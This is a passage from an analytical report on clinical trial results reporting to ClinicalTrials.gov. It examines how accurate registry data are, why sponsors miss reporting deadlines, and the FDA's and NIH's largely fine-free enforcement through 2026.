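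This is fairly strong evidence that the main results are usually accurate when a company has also submitted the trial to the FDA. It's much weaker evidence about a university's trial, or about a drug that failed, because all 100 trials supported successful applications.

The registry gives readers more information about harms than journals do, but there is little evidence on whether its counts are correct. Of 96 trials with serious adverse events, researchers could compare the registry's counts with the FDA's reviews for only 14, and the numbers differed in seven. They could compare deaths in 25 of 62 trials, and the numbers differed in 17. The FDA's reviews often combine harms from several trials, so researchers can't use them to check the counts for a single trial.

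### Planned outcomes against published ones

The registry's dated record of each trial's planned outcomes can also expose omissions in journal articles. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported in articles with those planned before each trial began, for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They took the planned outcomes from the protocol for the 29 trials where a suitable one was public, and from the registry entry for the rest. If an article declared that an outcome had changed, they counted that outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons to change a plan.

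The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had a discrepancy that called for a correction. The most serious kind, leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether, occurred in 13 trials (19%).

Undeclared changes can make a useless treatment look effective, because a team that measures many things will probably find something significant by chance. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this effect. The changes favored significant results in half of the trials.

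The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors disagreed with the standard. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for example, suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect a study's main results. Editors have to choose what fits in an article, but readers can't judge whether an omission was harmless if they don't know about it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* reviews 89 articles, and this team's was the only one in which researchers had tried to correct the published record.

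COMPare shows why a registry with a fixed list of outcomes is useful even for trials published in the best journals. But it tested journal articles, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the results posted on the registry match the registered plan.

### What a fixed template secures

Registry entries tend to be more complete than articles on items for which the registry's form has a table, but they can lose this advantage on other items. In one comparison of safety reporting, all the registry entries gave complete data on serious adverse events, compared with 79% of articles. Only 63% of registry entries gave complete data on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event, compared with 93% of articles. The form has tables for adverse events, but it records withdrawals only among the reasons for not completing the trial. This pattern suggests that the form itself, rather than greater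 honesty among sponsors, explains much of the registry's advantage in reporting harms.

A results table can be completely filled in and still leave out some of the trial's participants. In a sample of 700 posted results, Zarin and colleagues found that 24% reported results for 90% or less of the participants. The template shows how many people each analysis included, so a reader can see that some are missing, but it can't recover their data.

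Entries that follow the template can still be hard for patients to understand. DIA Global Forum reported on a check of 50 posted results. All of them gave basic background on the study, but rarely in plain language.

A more serious weakness is that sponsors can register vague outcomes. Zarin and colleagues examined the first primary outcome of 100 trials as the sponsors had originally registered it. In 36 trials, the sponsor had named only a general area, such as anxiety. In another 25, the sponsor had also named a specific measurement, such as the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, but not how they would express each patient's result. Only 13 outcomes were fully specific, such as the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half.

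Sponsors have to be specific on the results form, but by then they have seen the data. A sponsor that registered "anxiety" could try several questionnaires and several ways of summarizing the scores, then post the most favorable combination. The entry would not contradict the registration. The protocol and statistical analysis plan, which sponsors must now upload with their results, might expose the choice. But under the 2018 criteria, reviewers check those documents for things like language, date and improper redactions, and are not required to compare the planned analysis with the posted one.

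## Who fails to report, and why

Outsiders can only check results that a sponsor has posted, and in April 2025 more than 5,600 overdue trials had no posted results. The right remedy depends on why results are missing. A company that is hiding a failed drug may need the threat of a large fine, whereas a researcher whose grant has run out may need someone to fill in the form. Those who study missing results have to infer the reason from which sponsors fail to report and what the people who handle submissions say.

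### Sponsor type and size

Companies have usually had better reporting records than universities, and government agencies have often had the worst. DeVito and colleagues compared the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019, adjusting for factors such as phase, location and the number of trials the sponsor had registered. Companies had 3.08 times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The odds are the number of trials reported on time divided by the number that weren't, so if 30% of university trials were on time, odds 3.08 times as high would mean about 57% for companies. US government agencies reported only 31.4% of their trials on time, although they had just 194 due.

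Companies had 1.62 times the odds of universities of reporting results at all, a smaller gap than for reporting on time. Many universities evidently posted results after the deadline. Overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them.

The sponsor's size made a much bigger difference than its type. DeVito and colleagues sorted sponsors into four groups by how many trials they had registered. Compared with the smallest sponsors, the largest had 11.84 times the odds of reporting on time and 17.11 times the odds of reporting at all. If the smallest sponsors reported 30% of their trials, an odds ratio of 17.11 would mean the largest reported about 88%. The model adjusted for size and type together, so companies didn't report better merely because they run more trials.

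*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, the 2015 audit by Anderson's team, also found that companies had the highest reporting rate, although it grouped trials by funder. The raw rates, from The Hospitalist's *Clinical trial mandate not being followed*, understate the companies' lead because many more of the industry-funded trials were not required to report. The last column of the table corrects for this, but its figures are upper limits because they assume that every on-time report came from a trial that was required to report.

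| Funder | Reported within 12 months | Estimated share with no duty | On-time rate among trials with a duty, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17% | 45% | 31% |
| NIH | 8.1% | 6% | 8.6% |
| Other government or academic | 5.7% | 9% | 6.3% |

Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, counted hospitals and universities separately. Among trials that passed all her filters, companies had posted results for 39%, hospitals for 32%, universities for 10% and government bodies for 6%. These shares are rough, because there were only 65 hospital trials and because her groups together contain more trials than she counted as completed, so some had probably not finished.

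NIH-funded cancer trials had results more often than industry-funded ones, but this doesn't contradict the finding that companies are better at meeting the legal deadline. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found results for 64.0% of NIH-funded trials, 55.8% of industry-funded trials, and a smaller share of trials with other academic or nonprofit funding. These figures count journal articles and include trials outside the law, some of which the NIH's own policy covers.

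Most of these figures are old, but Fagan's law review article *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) cites a September 2025 analysis of individual sponsors that also found higher compliance in industry than in academia.

### Concealment of bad results

When the FDA announced its reminders in April 2026, Commissioner Makary said that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". If this is the main reason results are missing, most of the missing results should be unfavorable, and the sponsors with the most money at stake should have the worst reporting records. The FDA gave no figures on how many of the missing results were unfavorable. Its reminders also covered some publicly funded trials, whose sponsors may have no share price to protect.

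Companies have hidden results before. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes how GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease. These cases came before the 2007 law and helped create the demand for it, but they don't explain why results are missing now.

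Negative trials tend to reach journals later. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* describes one group of studies in which the median time to publication was 4.8 years for positive results and 8.0 years for negative ones. A smaller comparison of 53 trials found no difference. In a third comparison, researchers took a median of 1 year to submit a positive trial and 1.6 years to submit a negative one, and journals then took 0.8 and 1.1 years to publish them. Most of the extra delay for negative trials in that comparison therefore came before submission. Some of those researchers may have been hiding a failure, but others may have expected a rejection and put off writing the paper.

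These delays may not occur on the registry, because it has no editor who can reject a dull result. Sponsors do post many disappointing results there. In the sample Dechartres and colleagues studied, about half of the posted results that could be tested for statistical significance were not significant.

Sponsors could still be concealing many failed trials. Suppose that 60 of every 100 trials fail, and that sponsors post all 40 successes but only 38 of the failures. Then 51% of the posted results would be significant, the same share as in the sample, even though 22 failures were missing. To test for this, researchers would need to get the results of the unposted trials from another source.

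Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to hide results, yet they report more often than other sponsors, which is evidence against concealment as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence about the small number of trials where the stakes are highest, some of which could be among the overdue company trials that stay unreported. Those overdue trials could also belong to start-ups that have closed, or to companies that wrongly think they are exempt.

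A company with a failed drug has also often been able to lawfully withhold its trial results. Older trials of never-approved products are still exempt from reporting, and delay certificates can postpone the results of newer ones. An audit for breaches of the law would miss both the exempt and the postponed results.

Some sponsors worry about commercial secrets. Between December 2022 and February 2023, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which partners with the FDA, surveyed 92 people involved in registry submissions. According to CTTI's *Improving Timely, Accurate, and Complete Registration and Reporting of Summary Results Information* (2024), 37 of them (40%) named concern about disclosing competitive data as an obstacle to reporting. Only 29 of the 92 worked in industry, so at least eight of the 37 worked elsewhere. A company might also worry that reporting a successful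 trial would help its competitors, so this answer isn't an admission of hiding failures.

If concealment is the problem, the remedy is a penalty larger than the gain from concealing results. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues put the FDA's fines, adjusted for inflation, at $14,724 per trial per day (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, 2025). That is about $5.4 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of sales for a drug that earns $1 billion a year. For the most valuable drugs, Fagan also suggests shortening the period of legal protection from competition.

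### Inertia and cost

Fagan argues that concealment explains missing results only in the trials with the most money at stake. In what he calls the "long-tail" of small academic and early-stage trials, the grant ends and the staff move to other projects before anyone has prepared the results. The researcher then has to find several days to write a report that brings little credit.

He estimates the cost from published figures. Entering the results takes about 40 hours, and a freelance medical writer charges $60 to $80 an hour, so the writing costs $2,400 to $3,200. Johns Hopkins University charges another $2,211 in administrative fees to close a trial, bringing the total to roughly $4,600 to $5,400. This is a tiny part of a multimillion-dollar trial budget, so the main difficulty is probably that nobody set the money aside while the grant was still open.

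If inertia is the main cause, sponsors with few trials and few staff should do worst, which fits the large effect of sponsor size. Many results should also arrive late regardless of what they show, and universities' results are often late. We would also expect researchers to publish trials in journals, which helps their careers, and neglect the registry.

Universities often publish trial results in journals without posting them on the registry. Malički and colleagues found journal articles for 750 of their 1,091 California trials but registry results for only 500, so at least 250 trials had a published article and no posted results. The law didn't cover many of these trials. An article can leave out an inconvenient outcome, but a team that wanted to hide a trial would be unlikely to publish it. *Fresh Doubts Cast on Reporting of Results by Top Academic Centers* (Ward, 2016) reports a similar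 gap at major US academic centers, where researchers published 29% of completed trials within two years but reported only 13% on the registry.

Universities used to give little staff time to trial reporting. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of the administrators of US academic accounts on the registry, carried out just before sponsors had to comply with the Final Rule. (An account can belong to a whole university or to a single school or hospital within it.) The survey produced usable answers for 366 of 783 accounts. Only 35% had a policy on reporting results, and 19% used software to monitor compliance. Where an institution had assigned staff, the median was 0.08 of a full-time job, or about three hours a week. Better-prepared institutions were probably more likely to answer, so these figures may overstate how prepared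 institutions were overall.

Institutions were also poorly prepared for researchers who changed jobs. Only 24% of the registration policies covered investigators who left. When an investigator leaves, the legal duty to report can return to the university, which may no longer employ anyone who knows the data.

Keyes and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and received 162 responses. The share with a results policy had risen to 68%, and median staffing had risen to half a full-time job. Part of this rise may come from a change in who answered, because every cancer center designated by the National Cancer Institute took part, and these centers held nearly half of the responding accounts. Outside these centers, 59% had a results policy, still well above the 35% in the earlier survey, but median staffing was only 0.12 of a full-time job, or about five hours a week. Only 34% of all respondents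 had a policy that covered departing investigators.

It's less clear that results go unreported because nobody is responsible for reporting them. In the CTTI survey, only 12% of respondents said that it was unclear who was responsible for reporting in general, whereas 43.5% complained of investigators or study leads who didn't respond. In slides from its interviews, CTTI (2024) noted that investigators can have "limited incentive to stay on top of deadlines". But only one of the 92 survey respondents was a principal investigator. The rest were mostly compliance staff, who may blame a lack of interest for delays that investigators would put down to a lack of time.

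Government agencies have permanent staff and don't depend on grants that expire, so inertia doesn't explain their poor record as easily. Perhaps nobody there expected to face consequences for missing a deadline, and the same may have been true at universities. Only one of the institutions that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues surveyed had ever penalized an investigator for failing to comply. A quarter of the CTTI respondents named a lack of concern about the consequences as an obstacle to reporting results.

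Sponsors that fail to report out of inertia need practical help, such as a permanent office that tracks deadlines and prepares the entry before the staff leave. *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) describes a "dramatic turnaround" at Stanford University over 17 months, after it set up a central office and began sending compliance reports to department heads. Fagan proposes paying sponsors $3,000 to $5,000 for each compliant upload, funded by insurers, AI developers and others who want bulk access to the data. The payments would remove the cost barrier, but they would also go to many sponsors who would have reported anyway.

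### Doubt about whether the law applies

A sponsor may also miss a deadline because it doesn't know it has one. This was the most common kind of difficulty in the CTTI survey. Of the respondents, 56.5% said that responsible parties didn't understand which trials' results they had to submit, and 51.1% said the same about the timelines. Confusion about when to report unsuccessful trials was mentioned by 48.9%, and the same share said that responsible parties didn't see why they had to post results they had already published. The law is clear on both points, so a short guide could correct these mistakes.

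Doubt about which trials are covered does not seem to be the main cause of late and missing results. The on-time rate stopped improving after July 2018, even though the Final Rule had set clear tests for coverage. DeVito and colleagues also found that definitely covered trials were, if anything, less likely to report than "probably" covered ones. But clear tests remove doubt only if people read them, and CTTI respondents were still describing confusion about six years after the rule took effect.

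The differences between sponsors don't fit a simple version of this explanation either. Companies run many trials that the law exempts or whose status depends on an approval, so they should have more reason than universities to doubt whether a trial must be reported. They still report better, probably because they have lawyers to resolve such doubts and know the approval status of their own products. Doubt may therefore reduce reporting mostly at institutions that are already short of staff. It might also explain why trials held entirely outside the United States had less than half the odds of reporting of US-only trials, although foreign sponsors may just fear the FDA less.

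Sometimes the sponsor is right that the law doesn't apply. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials that lacked registry results in October 2020, more than 395 days after their primary completion dates. Only four of them violated the US law. That number is probably too low, because it excludes older trials affected by the *Seife* ruling, but the law still didn't require most of the missing results. Doctors lack the information either way. Enforcing the current law would recover few of these results, so the remedy would be a broader law.

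For covered trials, the remedy is guidance. In the CTTI survey, 77% of respondents wanted tutorials and tip sheets when the rules change, and 70% wanted a list of common mistakes. The registry could also notify each sponsor whether its trial appears to be covered and when the results are due, so that fewer sponsors could say they didn't know.

### Why large companies often do better

Large companies have the strongest commercial reasons to hide results, but they also have compliance departments, staff who track reporting deadlines, and data that stay with the company when an employee leaves. In an interview quoted by The Hospitalist, Monique Anderson, who led the 2015 audit, said that many companies had adopted disclosure policies since the law passed, while universities might lack the knowledge or resources to report on time. She also noted that critics had singled out industry for selective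 reporting. After the paroxetine case, a large drug company could expect journalists and lawyers to notice a missing trial, but a university department with one overdue trial attracted little attention.

A company that will seek FDA approval for its next drug also has good reason to avoid a dispute with the agency over an old one, while a university researcher may never submit an application. Consistent with this explanation, the 2015 audit found that trials with FDA oversight and later-phase trials were more likely to be reported on time. But the law is also more likely to cover such trials, so part of the association may reflect which trials had to report.

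The studies don't separate the effects of compliance staff, publicity and dealings with the regulator, and large companies usually have all three. A start-up whose only product failed may have none of them. It has no later drug to protect, and it may need to keep its investors' confidence. Industry averages combine such firms with the largest drug companies, so they probably make small companies look more reliable than they are.

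## How the FDA has enforced the law

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to fine sponsors that don't report their trial results, but by the autumn of 2026 the agency had never fined one. It has relied on warning letters instead. The FDA argues that the letters work, so it rarely needs to go further. Its critics reply that most sponsors with overdue results never receive a letter.

### From a reminder to a fine

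The FDA's mildest step is a reminder, such as a webinar, a press release or an email, which has no legal effect.

A Preliminary Notice of Noncompliance, or Pre-Notice, is more serious. In this letter about a specific trial, the FDA tells the responsible party that it may have broken the reporting law and asks it to correct any problem within 30 days. According to the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* page, staff then review the trial record and other information to decide whether the party broke the law.

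If the FDA decides that a violation occurred, the law requires it to issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which is a formal and public finding. But the FDA controls how long its review takes, so a case can stay at the Pre-Notice stage for a year or more.

A party that receives a Notice has 30 days to correct the violation. If it doesn't, the FDA can seek a civil money penalty that grows each day. The FDA can also seek an injunction (a court order to comply) or criminal prosecution. It warns in its Pre-Notices that it may do either without further notice, so it doesn't have to try a fine first.

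The NIH can also withhold grant money from the research it funds. According to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, a company that spoke well of its pipeline while withholding bad results could face securities fraud claims from investors, whether or not the FDA imposed a fine.

### Pre-Notices and Notices since 2013

In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 Pre-Notices from 2013 to 24 April 2026 and eight Notices since 2021. On 7 July 2026, a table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of Notices and penalties listed the same eight Notices and no penalty for any of them.

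The FDA has sent most of its Pre-Notices since 2020. It lists 15 from November 2013 to March 2016, and then none until 28 February 2020. The first results under the Final Rule were due in January 2018, so the FDA sent no Pre-Notices during the first two years of the new deadlines. From 2020 to 2024 it sent roughly 20 to 40 a year.

For a long time, outsiders had to file a records request to see these letters. One request produced 58 Pre-Notices from 2013 to April 2021, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. One notice was for a missing registration, and the other 57 were for missing trial information.

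The FDA has usually waited many months between a Pre-Notice and a Notice. The table combines the dates on its two lists.

| Recipient | Pre-Notice | Notice | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 |
| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 |
| An individual investigator | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 |
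| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 |

The eighth Notice went to another individual investigator, and the FDA's table gives no date for it.

Even the fastest of these cases took about nine months, although the FDA had asked each party to act within 30 days. The waits have also grown longer. The FDA may have become more patient, or it may have too few staff for the work, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

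The FDA lists a response letter for six of the eight Notices, but these letters don't reliably indicate how quickly the parties reported. Acceleron submitted its results within a day of its Notice, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*, yet its response letter is dated almost eight months later. The letter probably marks when the FDA closed the file. The lack of a letter for Mezzion and the eighth recipient therefore doesn't show that their results were still missing in July 2026.

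Lawyers have tended to read each new step by the FDA as the start of a crackdown. After the FADOI Notice, for example, Morgan Lewis' *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025) suggested that the FDA might be about to enforce the law more often, but the next dated Notice did not come until 13 months later.

### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The number of recipients was more than nine times the number of Pre-Notices the FDA had sent in the previous twelve years. The FDA called the messages an "extra step" to give recipients a chance to comply before it considered regulatory action.

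Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial* explains that the messages were not formal Notices and didn't start the 30-day period after which daily fines can begin. They also took much less work to send than Pre-Notices. The FDA described the process to the magazine Undark, whose article the Good Men Project reposted as *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. The agency said it had searched the registry for trials that the law probably covered and that were more than a year past their primary completion date with no submitted results. It then used "broad, automated email" instead of the case-by-case review that comes before formal action.

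The search seems to have included some trials with valid delay certificates, as Citeline noticed. This is a fairly minor problem for a reminder, because sponsors with certificates can ignore the email and it still alerts sponsors that had forgotten a trial.

TranspariMED, a campaign group, had recommended this approach to the FDA. Its *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) predicts that sponsors will make hundreds of missing results public. The group's founder, Till Bruckner, also expects the messages to reduce the number of trials the FDA has to check by hand, which would make later enforcement easier.

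Other supporters of trial reporting were less impressed. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had helped petition the FDA for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to impose fines. Nicholas DeVito, who helps run the TrialsTracker, welcomed the messages but told Undark they could be a one-off. His doubt seems the most important, because trials become overdue every month and the FDA hasn't committed to sending more messages.

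The FDA's leadership has also changed. As head of its drug center, George Tidmarsh promised that the agency would keep holding noncompliant parties to account (Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*), but he had left that post before the April announcement. Makary, who made the announcement, was no longer commissioner by 15 September, when the FDA (2026) identified Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner in an unrelated press release.

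### The letters of October 2026

The FDA nevertheless sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, Fierce Biotech).

The two letters are probably formal Notices. Russo describes them in the terms the FDA uses for Notices, including the 30 days to act before the agency can pursue enforcement. Duchesnay had also received a Pre-Notice in March, so a Notice would be the usual next step. But the FDA's table of 7 July predates the letters, so it can't confirm their status. If both are Notices, the FDA has issued ten since 2021.

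There is no sign that a fine has followed. A fine before Russo's article appeared on 25 November would have been surprising, because the 30-day period had just ended or was about to end, and a company can demand a hearing before it has to pay.

The Duchesnay case shows how slowly the process can move. The company's trial tested Diclegis, an approved drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, in 128 pregnant girls aged 12 to 17. *Unreported clinical trial of the week* (DeVito, Persaud and Goldacre, 2018) publicly identified the trial as overdue in June 2018. In April 2025 the FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT02045901* page still listed it as overdue, seven years after its deadline. The FDA signed the Pre-Notice on 17 March 2026, nearly eight years after outsiders had pointed out the missing results.

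In a footnote to that letter, the FDA acknowledged that Duchesnay had entered results into the registry's system as recently as 9 June 2022 but hadn't completed the submission. This is some evidence against deliberate concealment, although a company could also start an entry and then decide not to finish it. In either case, an earlier letter might have been enough to get the results posted.

### How large a fine could be

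The Act provides for two penalties, which the FDA quotes in its letter to Duchesnay. The FDA can seek up to $10,000 in total for all violations decided in a single proceeding. If the party doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a Notice, the FDA can also seek up to $10,000 for each day after that until the party does.

For example, suppose that a sponsor receives a Notice about one trial and submits the missing results 130 days later. The maximum fine, before any adjustment for inflation, is:

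- a single sum of $10,000;
- a daily fine for the 100 days after day 30, or 100 × $10,000 = $1,000,000;
- $1,010,000 in total.

The government raises these amounts each year for inflation. If both penalties had risen to $14,724, the daily fine Keyes and colleagues gave, the total would be about $1.49 million.

A sponsor that submits its results 29 days after the Notice would owe at most $10,000, even if the results were eight years late. The FDA also considers corrective action when deciding on a penalty, so the sponsor would probably owe nothing. The large fines are for ignoring a Notice, so a sponsor that only wants to avoid a large fine can wait for the Notice and then post its results promptly. Judging by past cases, it will get a Pre-Notice at least nine months earlier, warning that a Notice may follow.

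Some well-known estimates of uncollected fines are misleading, because daily fines can only follow a Notice and the FDA has issued very few. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, by the advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), puts the total at $62 billion. UAEM's announcement, *Transforming Clinical Trial Results*, describes this as almost nine times the FDA's budget. Undark reported a TrialsTracker estimate of more than $120 billion. To collect sums like these, the FDA would have had to send Notices for thousands of trials, and the sponsors would have had to ignore them for years. Most sponsors would surely have posted their results long before the fines reached that level. That would have been a better outcome than the fines, and the FDA can fairly be criticized for not sending the Notices.

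### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

In February 2023 UAEM filed a citizen petition, a formal request that a federal agency must answer. UAEM asked the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year until compliance materially improved, to issue Notices more strictly when parties ignored a Pre-Notice, and to fine those that still refused to comply. It also asked for new priorities and a public list of Pre-Notices.

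The FDA (2024) replied a year later. It agreed to publish the Pre-Notices, and had posted all the earlier ones on 4 December 2023. It also agreed to consider UAEM's priorities if it revised its guidance on penalties. It refused the other requests, and its reasons are the fullest public explanation of why it has never fined anyone.

One reason is that checking a trial takes work. The FDA wrote that no software could reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff had to read confidential documents for each one. They also looked at journal articles and the sponsor's public statements and other trials. TranspariMED accepts this point and blames the way Congress wrote the law.

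The checks help explain why Pre-Notices take so long to produce. They explain the absence of fines less well, because by the time the FDA issues a Notice, it has already decided that the law covers the trial and that the party broke it. A Pre-Notice alleges only potential noncompliance, and for trials begun since January 2017, the registry's fields usually show whether the law applies. So the FDA could probably send Pre-Notices for the clear cases after a much lighter check and let the recipients point out any mistakes.

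Another reason is that proving a case takes a lot of work for a fine that might be only $10,000. The FDA would have to assemble its evidence and choose its witnesses before filing a complaint, and then show that a violation was more likely than not. The accused party has a right to limited discovery (access to the other side's evidence) and to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can then appeal to a board within HHS, and a party that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.

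The facts in most cases of late or missing results are simple, because the registry records whether and when a trial submitted them. The hard question is whether the law covers the trial, and the FDA will already have examined that. A first case would also be worth more than the fine, because thousands of other sponsors would hear about it.

The FDA also has other duties, and it wrote that it directs its limited compliance staff to the work with the greatest and most direct effect on public health, such as evaluating inspection reports on sponsors and clinical investigators. An unsafe trial that is still enrolling patients does seem more urgent than an old one with missing results, and outsiders can't easily dispute the FDA's priorities without knowing what the staff would otherwise be doing.

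Finally, the FDA pointed out that nobody can make it impose a fine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FDA quoted the Court's view that such decisions are "generally committed to an agency's absolute discretion". The ruling lets the FDA decline to fine sponsors, but it doesn't show that declining is wise.

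Congress did limit this discretion in one respect, by requiring the FDA to issue a Notice whenever it determines that a party has broken the law. But this requirement has little force if the FDA doesn't have to make that determination.

### Which trials the FDA puts first

UAEM wanted the FDA to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, especially widely used ones. The FDA gives priority to trials of unapproved products, to parties that often break the rules, and to trials in vulnerable groups such as children. It argues that doctors can already learn about approved products from their labels and from the FDA's published reviews, which draw on much more data than the registry holds.

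That argument is fairly strong for the trials that supported a drug's approval, but weaker for trials that finish after approval, because their results may never appear in a published FDA review. UAEM's approach would probably help more of today's patients, while the FDA's would do more to reveal the trial results of failed drugs, which may not be public anywhere but the registry.

The FDA's priorities may explain who receives its letters. About seven in ten recipients on its list up to October 2024 are companies, many of them small firms developing new drugs. The rest are mostly individual investigators, universities and hospitals. Universities have worse reporting records than companies, so the kinds of sponsor that miss more deadlines aren't consistently more likely to get a letter. DeVito complained to Undark that how the FDA chose its targets was opaque.

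### Whether the letters are enough

The FDA defends its record by saying that it wants trial results and usually gets them without a fine. It calls Pre-Notices "very effective". By 4 December 2023 it had issued five Notices, and it reported that all five cases had been resolved. Acceleron's prompt response fits this account, although the company had ignored an earlier letter. If a sponsor posts its results the day after a Notice, a fine would add little to the public record.

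However, the FDA counted some Pre-Notice cases as "resolved" without getting any results, for instance because the company no longer existed. It gave no breakdown for the five Notices.

The FDA also said that it had carried out more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators since the Final Rule took effect, and had found few breaches of the reporting law. But outside audits found that in 2019, more than a third of the trials that were due to report had no results. This is probably because the FDA inspects an unusual group of sponsors, such as those applying for approval of a drug, and because they fix problems quickly when an inspector is there. Fewer than 5% of the Pre-Notices came from inspections or complaints, so the FDA mostly finds missing results in other ways.

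Even if the letters work, critics can object that the FDA sends far too few. In April 2025 the TrialsTracker listed about 5,650 overdue trials. At 40 letters a year and one trial per letter, the FDA would need about 140 years to cover them all. At the 250 letters a year that UAEM requested, it would still need more than 22 years. Some letters cover several trials, which would shorten these times, but new trials keep becoming overdue.

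The critics seem right. A high success rate among sponsors that receive letters shows how they respond to a letter, not whether fear of getting one makes other sponsors meet their deadlines. And the better the letters work, the harder it is to justify sending so few. The March 2026 messages partly address the objection, since they show that the FDA can reach thousands of sponsors cheaply.

Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, also blame most failures on poor processes and few on concealment. If they are right, a letter will be enough to get most sponsors to report. The FDA has not yet shown that it would fine the few that have decided not to.

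### NIH grants and the 2022 audit

The NIH can put pressure on the institutions it funds without going to court. The Act requires it to verify that a grantee has submitted all required results before it releases any remaining or future grant money. If results are missing, the NIH notifies the grantee and gives it 30 days to submit them.

The NIH's own reporting policy, announced in 2016, is also broader than the Act. Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* reported at the time that it covers all the trials the agency funds, including the phase 1 trials that the Act leaves out. The FDA can't enforce duties that come only from the terms of a grant, so the NIH has to enforce them itself.

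In August 2022 the HHS Inspector General, the department's independent auditor, published a review of 72 NIH-funded trials. The parties responsible for reporting had submitted results on time for 35 of them, late for 12, and not at all for the other 25. The auditors found that the NIH lacked adequate procedures to make sure results came in, took limited enforcement action when they didn't, and kept funding new research by the parties that had failed to report.

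The sample is small, but the finding about funding matters more than the exact rate. The FDA can attribute its lack of fines to hearings and burdens of proof, but the NIH had a simpler penalty and hardly used it either, so legal procedure probably isn't the whole explanation. The NIH may have been reluctant because cutting off a grant can stop useful research and harm people who had nothing to do with the missing results. It also wants the institutions it funds to succeed, which makes it an awkward enforcer.

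### What the absence of fines implies

If the FDA has sent 232 Pre-Notices and imposed no fines, we can calculate an upper bound on the chance that a Pre-Notice leads to a fine. Suppose this chance, *p*, is the same for every Pre-Notice and the cases are independent. The chance of no fines in 232 cases is then (1 − *p*)^232, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1.3%. If *p* were higher, the chance of no fines would be less than 5%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1.3%.

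This calculation is weaker than it looks because the cases all depend on one agency's policy, so they aren't independent. If a new commissioner started imposing fines, the chance of a fine could rise for every open case at once. Many of the cases are also unfinished. The FDA sent more than 60 of the 232 Pre-Notices after its October 2024 list, and it has sometimes taken two years just to reach a Notice.

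A bigger problem is that most recipients probably never gave the FDA a reason to fine them. The FDA can impose daily fines only after a Notice, so the eight Notices may be a better denominator. The same calculation with eight cases gives an upper bound of about 31%, which rules out very little. Some of those eight don't belong in the count either. Acceleron, for example, reported within a day. We would most like to know how the FDA treats a party that receives a Notice and still refuses to report after 30 days. There may have been no such party, in which case we can infer almost nothing from the absence of fines about how the FDA would treat one.

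The chance of a fine per Pre-Notice overstates the risk to a sponsor deciding whether to post a trial's overdue results. Most overdue trials had never led to a Pre-Notice, and a sponsor that received one could still avoid the daily fines by posting its results.

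## What has raised compliance

Sponsors have had little reason to fear a fine, but some have reported more results after a reminder, a warning letter or bad publicity. The best evidence is on reminders, because researchers tested them in a randomized trial. For most other measures, we can only compare reporting before and after a change, or between groups that also differed in other ways.

### Email reminders

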